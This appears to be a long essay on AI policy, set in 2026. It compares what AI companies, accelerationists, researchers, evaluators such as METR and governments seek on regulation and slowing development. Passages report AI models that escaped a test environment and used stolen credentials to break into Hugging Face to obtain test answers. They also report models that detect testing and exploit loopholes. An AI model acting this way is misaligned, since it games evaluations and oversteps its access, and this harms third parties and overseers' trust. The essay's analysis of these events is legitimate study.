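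Congress passed no licensing law, and the White House settled for voluntary commitments, which all five companies signed in July 2023. Google pledged to publish a safety report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft (2023) made additional promises, including to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks and to keep high-risk models "within human control". Nobody could enforce these commitments. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised report, and by August British lawmakers were accusing Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay (Nolan, 2025).

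By March 2025 the companies' requests had changed. President Trump had returned to office promising fewer rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones. When the White House invited comments on its AI plans that month, OpenAI asked for federal preemption, under which developers who voluntarily cooperated with the national government would get relief from state laws. Google also wanted one national framework in place of differing state rules. In May OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that compulsory government approval before a release would be "disastrous", two years after he had recommended licences to the same chamber. He could reasonably argue that Chinese competition had made delay riskier. The White House's hostility to regulation had also made it pointless to ask for licensing, and nobody can tell from the public record how much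 weight he gave to each consideration.

Anthropic's position changed less. Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws unless a national standard replaced them, and in July 2025 the company proposed a transparency law. The law would have required only the largest developers, those with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment, to publish their safety plans and test results. The proposal was much weaker than the compulsory testing Amodei had recommended in 2023.

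In September 2026, AI companies again asked for limits on AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that within 6 to 12 months swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require tests of new models, with the power to stop unsafe ones. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk, whose data centres have Anthropic as a major customer, wrote that "Dario is right". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, also agreed. According to the full headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), putting this into practice would be harder.

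In November Amodei turned the call into five principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The principles also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, and a broader effort to pace development. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thought it did not go far enough. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He expects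 making superintelligence safe to take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei's national slowdown could succeed if a year or two of extra safety work would be enough, but if Lifland is right, the United States would use up its lead before the work was done.

### Where the companies' interests diverge

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, why his company gave its models away. He argued that open weights spread power more widely and let outsiders find flaws. He also gave business reasons. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed system as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. The safety objection is that nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can remove its safeguards. A law requiring developers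 to withdraw dangerous models would therefore hurt Meta, and start-ups that build on open models, more than Anthropic. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Chip exports divide the companies along similar lines. Anthropic has consistently asked for stricter controls. Microsoft and Google, which sell cloud computing around the world, complained in 2025 about a rule that would also have limited exports to many friendly countries. Amodei also sees the controls as a condition of slowing down, because a country can slow only as much as its lead allows, and he expects chip restrictions to lengthen the American lead. The restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

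The companies mostly agree on energy. In 2025, Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. That October, OpenAI urged the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity every year for all uses. It also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. As local opposition grew, the companies began to make concessions. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to keep the cost of its data centres off residents' bills.

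| Company | How it makes money from AI | Request that sets it apart | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and paid access to its models | Public support for power and data centres | Cheaper capital for a very large building programme |
| Anthropic | Paid access, mainly for businesses | Strict chip controls and tests that can block a release | Weaker Chinese rivals, and rules close to its existing practice |
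| Google DeepMind | Advertising, cloud computing and subscriptions | Existing agencies instead of a new AI regulator | Regulators it already knows, and freer cloud sales abroad |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing, including other companies' models | Licences for data centres, in its 2023 plan | An advantage for companies that already run large, secure sites |
| Meta | Advertising | Freedom to release open weights | Free improvements from outsiders and no dependence on rivals |

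A company may sincerely support a proposal that benefits it, but knowing how it benefits helps predict which proposals it will drop under pressure. Anthropic's offer to let outsiders inspect its work places a burden on the company, so it is better evidence of conviction than its request for chip controls.

### Does a careful company at the frontier make AI safer?

The case for Anthropic's existence depends on how its rivals respond, and there is some evidence that they copy it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to use stronger safeguards for stronger models and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Altman made the same promise that day. A company with weak models or few customers would probably have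 had less influence.

The record on restraint is worse. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) recounts that the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began selling Claude only after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what was publicly available. It could then say that it was following the frontier, but within a few years it was among the companies leading it. In early 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and withdrew its promise to halt even if others did not. Berkowitz notes that the company has gone back and forth on whether slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile.

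A careful developer therefore seems to spread safety practices that demand little, such as publishing a framework, more easily than ones that require a large sacrifice, such as not building a model. Even this limited influence would be worth having if the race would have been just as fast without Anthropic. Nobody can be certain, but Anthropic has probably made progress faster by hiring many of the field's best researchers, raising enormous sums and giving OpenAI a strong competitor. For its defenders to be right, the safety benefits must outweigh that effect. The strongest evidence in their favour would be a case in which Anthropic gave up a valuable lead and its rivals slowed down too.

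### The accelerationist case

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) starts from the claim that technology is the main source of growth and that growth is the main cure for human misery. Andreessen argues that AI could speed up nearly every kind of problem-solving, including medicine, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He compares delaying AI that would have prevented deaths to murder. His second argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can direct it well. A regulator deciding which AI systems to permit would face the same difficulty. Andreessen also answers the objection that technology companies will get all the benefits. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create.

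Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeals to physics to justify developing AI quickly. Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a chip company. The two argue that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more of it. In their view, life, markets and AI all continue this process, so trying to halt it is futile and would make civilisation poorer. They profess no special loyalty to biological life, whereas Andreessen presents AI as a tool that serves people. Even if their physics is right, it does not follow that people should want what nature tends towards.

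The argument is more urgent for people who fear state power. A government that can license models can decide who has access to the most powerful technology, and a worldwide slowdown would require officials to monitor chips and data centres everywhere. Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him in a private meeting that only a few large companies would be allowed to work on advanced AI. That claim rests on his account and his business partner's, but people can worry about what a government might do with such powers without believing it.

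In an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen asked governments to let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, to leave open-source models alone, to prosecute crimes committed with AI under existing law and to use AI for defence. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in many AI start-ups, including Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and would profit if governments agreed.

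The argument about lost lives can be tested with a rough calculation. About 60 million people die each year. On the assumption most favourable to Andreessen, advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the probability of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of all deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. The threshold is far lower for people who also count future generations. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

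Accelerationists can reply that the risk is negligible or that delay would not reduce it. Andreessen made the first reply in a 2023 essay, arguing that AI is not alive and has no wants, so it has no reason to kill anyone. The agents that broke out of OpenAI in July 2026 weakened that reply, because they sought resources whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense. The second reply is stronger. It resembles Scott Alexander's objection to careful companies stopping alone, and Amodei argues against a pause partly on similar grounds.

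Some accelerationists now support a slower pace. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up its argument as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The argument is politically plausible, because a serious accident would probably bring harsher rules than a slowdown the industry planned itself.

### Would safety rules protect the largest companies?

Andreessen borrowed his version of the regulatory capture charge from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote about "Baptists and bootleggers". During American prohibition, preachers supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, while smugglers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. In AI, Andreessen suggests, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to shut out start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused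 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture in October 2023. When Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case "to stop open source" and to concentrate power in Anthropic, Berkowitz reports.

Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up with $10 million. Advocates of regulation answer that lawmakers can exempt small developers, as Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal did. Such an exemption protects most start-ups, but not a challenger just large enough to cross the threshold, which may be the company that could threaten the leaders. Exemptions also don't help much with open weights, because a rule that requires control over a model after release effectively bans releasing its weights.

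What the companies have asked for over time fits the charge less well. OpenAI had little reason to call compulsory approval disastrous two years after asking for licences if it had wanted them mainly to keep out competitors. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world in favour of regulation, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to class its general-purpose models as high-risk. In November 2024 the heads of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz jointly asked governments to regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs. The established company and the investors in its challengers both wanted less regulation.

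Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems lawmakers discuss, as a channel of influence. The interviews show what experts suspect, but they do not establish that any particular rule resulted from capture.

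*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposes a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, then show that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and worked for that change. A company's support for a law that might benefit it is not enough. For AI, persuasive evidence would be internal messages in which managers expected a rule to exclude rivals, followed by a law that contained the wording they had proposed and led to little safety benefit and fewer new competitors. It would also count if a company lobbied for a testing law but fought every provision that would have delayed its own models.

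### Different messages for different audiences

OpenAI's statements about its financing are one example of how a company's message can change with its audience. At a business conference in November 2025, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said that the company would welcome a government "backstop" for loans to build data centres. Within a day, Altman told the public that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

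Amodei changed his emphasis within a year. In January, he warned against "doomerism" and complained that sensational voices had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. In September, he called for a slowdown. He says he changed because AI began advancing much faster over the summer, and the July break-ins also happened between the two essays. Campaigners welcomed the September call, but in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Trump blames "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

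Microsoft promises to limit superintelligence but also intends to compete with the best AI developers. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, its chief, Mustafa Suleyman, promises systems that stay "within limits" and serve people. Fortune (2025) saw the word "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with rivals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes him telling a business publication that Microsoft must be "self-sufficient in AI" and train models at the state of the art. He also calls himself an "accelerationist", according to The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI*. Customers and officials hear about the limits, while investors and possible recruits hear about the plan to compete. Both messages can be true, but a company that insists on limits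 may fall behind, and Microsoft doesn't say in either which aim would then take priority.

Microsoft gave a partial answer on 14 September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). Microsoft had been working on it for five to six months, so the work began well before Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September.

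That ranking could cost Microsoft money, because customers pay for finished work and a model that follows the code will sometimes leave a job undone when finishing it would require breaking a rule. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and nobody can tell whether a model will obey a document just by reading it. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) identifies a larger gap, which is that the code covers only the models Microsoft makes itself. Microsoft also sells access to models it hosts for other companies, and the code does not govern those.

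### Google DeepMind on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Google DeepMind has described its own progress in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

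On 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). By this he meant AI systems that help researchers design, train and debug their successors. He also credited it with the faster launch schedule, under which Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). He did not claim that the process runs without people.

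Much of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. AI can make one part of the work much faster while the whole barely speeds up. If writing code took a tenth of the time needed to develop a model, writing it instantly would shorten development by only a tenth. AI may also be offsetting a slowdown, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. In that case, it could be a major cause of progress even though the rate of progress stayed the same. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

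The two accounts still differ on Argon. The October report attributes its unusually good score to computing power and investment, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit for four models, including Argon. Both explanations may be partly right, but Google has not published how much of the gain each accounts for. The three later models came out within weeks, so the underlying facts had little time to change. Each account also suited its audience. A finding of no significant acceleration reassures regulators that the company is far from a dangerous threshold, while the *Financial Times* interview presented Google to investors and researchers as keeping up with its rivals. Kavukcuoglu's launch announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), was written for customers and promoted the model for coding, office work and cyber defence.

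Outside inspection could settle such questions, but only if companies allow inspectors to publish what they find. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. A company would have this reason for secrecy whether it wanted to slow the race or win it.

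## What technical researchers ask for

Technical researchers work for AI companies, universities and independent evaluators such as METR, whose staff inspect other researchers' work. A researcher's employer largely determines which models they can examine, who funds the work and how much of it the public can read. It therefore also shapes what researchers ask of one another and of governments.

### Researchers inside the companies

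Company staff can study advanced AI more closely than outside researchers because they can examine a model while it is still in training and run experiments that need more computing power than a university has. Those who work on safety mostly study alignment, which means getting a model to act as its makers intend, and interpretability, which means using the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. They often write for colleagues first. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic circulated an essay inside the company about a month before he published it as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

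Technical researchers' employers pay them well and decide what they may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also said that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts are anonymous and describe only one company. If they are accurate, a published finding that embarrasses the author's employer deserves more weight than one that flatters it, because it was published despite more objections.

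Company researchers have asked their employers for freedom to speak. Engadget reported that in 2024 former employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who voice safety concerns and to support an anonymous way of warning regulators and the public. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and an end to agreements that bar employees from disparaging the company.

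### University scientists

University scientists can choose questions that have no commercial use, or whose answers a company would dislike, but they study the strongest models mostly from outside. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. The average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Universities, public grants and private donors pay for the work. Academics write for other scientists and usually post their papers online before peer review, because journals are slow.

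Technical researchers ask companies for access to their models and governments for computing power. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Without that promise, a researcher may lose access to a model for showing that its safeguards fail.

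In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The researchers would benefit, since some of that money would go to their own field. Meeting the demand would also cost the companies far more than publishing a safety policy does.

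### Independent evaluators

Evaluators test models and check companies' claims about them. METR, the evaluator with the closest access to Anthropic, is a donor-funded non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but that it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Its scarcest resource is therefore probably access to companies rather than money.

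METR's researchers write for companies, governments and the public. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026). In March 2025, METR had asked the White House to help AI companies improve their security and to lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers should measure dangerous capabilities. It also wanted the government to prepare to require reports on training runs, in case that became necessary.

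Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in her own name. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. She argues that researchers first need far more concrete evidence about how models misbehave and what companies do about it. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish that evidence, so that rival companies can copy what works and other scientists can judge both the investigators and the companies.

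Anthropic prefers a different arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company shows evaluators, rather than the public, information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and the evaluators then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Evaluators can therefore see more than a company would publish. But if the company keeps the most important evidence from the public, readers have to trust the evaluators' judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid. The two positions conflict most over the details of model training, which are valuable to both safety researchers and competitors.

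### What scientists agree on

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared account of the evidence. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition, published in February 2026, had contributions from more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and by international organisations such as the United Nations.

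The authors treat several findings as established. AI systems had improved quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision, though they still failed at some simple tasks. Criminals were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in tests, so good behaviour before release is a weaker guide to behaviour afterwards.

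The experts disagreed about how fast capabilities would grow by 2030, how much AI would affect employment, and whether people might lose control of AI. Some considered loss of control implausible and others likely. The authors judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities it would require, though those abilities were improving.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the break-ins that followed five months later, in July. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Models were already known to exploit loopholes in tests, but breaking into another company to do so was much more serious. The episode is also relevant to the disputed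 question of control, but it does not show that people were unable to regain control, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own.

The report makes no policy recommendations, for good reasons. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Science can't settle which mistake is worse, because two people who both put the chance of a disaster at 5% can disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce it. A more practical reason is that governments with opposing policies nominated some of the experts, and a report that recommended licences or a pause would lose some of their support. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change follows a similar rule. The drawback is that institution builders can cite the report for the risks it describes, and accelerationists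 can cite it for its uncertainties.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models, in which it rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, and that the misalignment already known about should do little harm. The researchers think it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that they have missed and that affects its behaviour everywhere. They base this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which they deliberately trained models badly, a study of how they trained the current models, and tests of how the current models behave. Misalignment that appears only in certain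 situations is harder to rule out, so they rely partly on monitoring and other safeguards to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reason matters because good safeguards might keep working as models improve, while protection that comes from a model's limitations disappears once the model overcomes them.

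The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has more than once accepted Anthropic's conclusions without accepting the case for them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of the argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly designed, and in which Anthropic had mistakenly counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from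 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The threshold is of limited use as a warning if Anthropic and METR can't agree on whether a model has crossed it.

Critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

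The October review is evidence against the suspicion that METR is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, and did neither. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish, while a bank supervisor can call on a regulator with legal powers. Anthropic has since given up some of its control. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators would get access similar to an employee's, with no company veto over their findings. But Anthropic could still remove non-public information from METR's November assessment of how fast the company's research was advancing, though METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the missing information.

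### The employees' letter on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter does not specify these means. Experts who spoke to Nolan had in mind neutral, government-backed ways to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules.

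The first day's list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Signatories included Amodei; Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count of the named and anonymous signatories on the letter's website, compared with the numbers of employees on LinkedIn.

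| Company | Signatories counted | Share of employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Senior researchers signed the letter at a much higher rate than other staff, according to Mowshowitz. Many employees may not have seen the letter on its first day or may not work on models, so the low overall shares do not mean that everyone who did not sign disagreed.

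OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. OpenAI thought the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its research on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare for new capabilities, and that the break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its training. By late September both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety, according to Cotra. Because their employers supported the request, most signatories risked little by signing, though those who signed anonymously may have seen more risk.

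The letter calls for preparation for a slowdown without saying that one is needed now, so people with very different fears could sign it. It also uses "pace" instead of "pause", and mentions systems beyond human control without mentioning extinction. Mowshowitz regards these choices as skilful drafting. Among the signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought humanity had to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee opposes stopping and looks forward to living alongside many superintelligences.

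Soares objected to the same choices. He thought the public would read "address emerging risks" as a reference to today's hacking incidents, while many signatories had the end of human civilisation in mind. He has a point about candour, but a blunter letter would have lost some signatories, and the government would have learned less about how many people in the industry want this option. The breadth of support is good evidence that researchers want a way to slow down, but weak evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

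The letter also left open whether any pacing scheme could cover models that anyone can download. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington* noted that some of the same companies had publicly championed openness days before the letter. Anthropic had not joined them, although it said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. They now disagree in public about where that work is leading. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio moved his own research towards safety and in 2025 founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that answers scientific questions without pursuing goals of its own.

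LeCun thinks predictions that AI will cause human extinction are absurd. He argues that language models understand too little about the physical world to become superintelligent, and that engineers will make better systems safe as they develop them, much as they did with jet engines. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds AI on different principles.

Technical researchers want different things from governments. Hinton and Bengio want binding oversight of the most capable models and much more money for safety research. LeCun wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not research, and he strongly supports open models. Each side could benefit from the policies it favors. A government that accepted Bengio's view would have more reason to fund work like his, and strict rules on developing models could hurt LeCun's company. Hinton quit his job at Google before he began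 warning the public, which makes a financial motive less plausible in his case.

LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines for AI research, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. One principle is that people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact. Scientists can accept this whether they think the expected impact is close to zero or enormous. Bengio later supported the 2023 pause letter, which asked companies to act on the danger immediately, but LeCun refused to sign it.

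### Mathematicians defend their discipline

Some scientists object to AI companies' conduct for reasons unrelated to safety. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

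In the past, a mathematician who settled a famous conjecture usually had to invent ideas that others could learn and apply elsewhere. An AI system may produce a proof that a computer can verify but nobody can yet explain. Companies can reply that anyone can study the proof, and that knowing whether a statement is true is useful in itself. That reply is adequate only if people are willing to spend years explaining results for which a company has already taken the credit.

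The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI and Anthropic do not follow it. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, so the question of credit now affects ordinary researchers as well as famous ones. Universities hire and promote mathematicians largely on their published results, so the signatories have a professional interest in who gets credit.

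Slower AI development would give mathematicians more time to absorb new results, but it would not meet either demand. A company could train its models slowly and safely and still advertise them with famous problems and name a machine as the author.

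## What institution builders propose and who supports it

Institution builders want AI companies to be inspected by bodies that answer to governments rather than to the companies themselves. These bodies would have more authority than METR, which can publish what it finds at Anthropic but cannot make the company act on its findings. Institution builders have set up testing institutes, passed laws, held summits and proposed treaties. Nearly all of them give public safety as their reason. Many also want their own country to lead in AI, and an agency that writes the rules gains staff, money and influence over companies based abroad.

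### Testing institutes

In early 2023 governments relied on what companies told them about advanced models, because they employed very few people who could test one. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that November, to give ministers and officials evidence of their own. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The institutes had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so they relied on the companies to cooperate.

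Both governments changed their institutes' focus in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and began assessing foreign models as well. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones, a finding that served national security and also helped American companies sell their models.

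*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, says CAISI has since been sidelined and is short of resources, and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Legislators disagree about its future. A draft federal law from June would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the bill that replaced it in July would give the work to a new under secretary. Rep. Whitesides's office has announced a bill that would have CAISI track how much of the research behind new AI systems is done by AI. The office presents the bill as a response to the employees' letter on pacing AI.

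CAISI's capacity matters more once a law depends on its tests. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring models to pass a federal assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement works only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. A government could pass a strict testing law and later weaken it by cutting the agency's budget.

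### Europe's binding law

The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the company must also test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The company does not need permission to release the model. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

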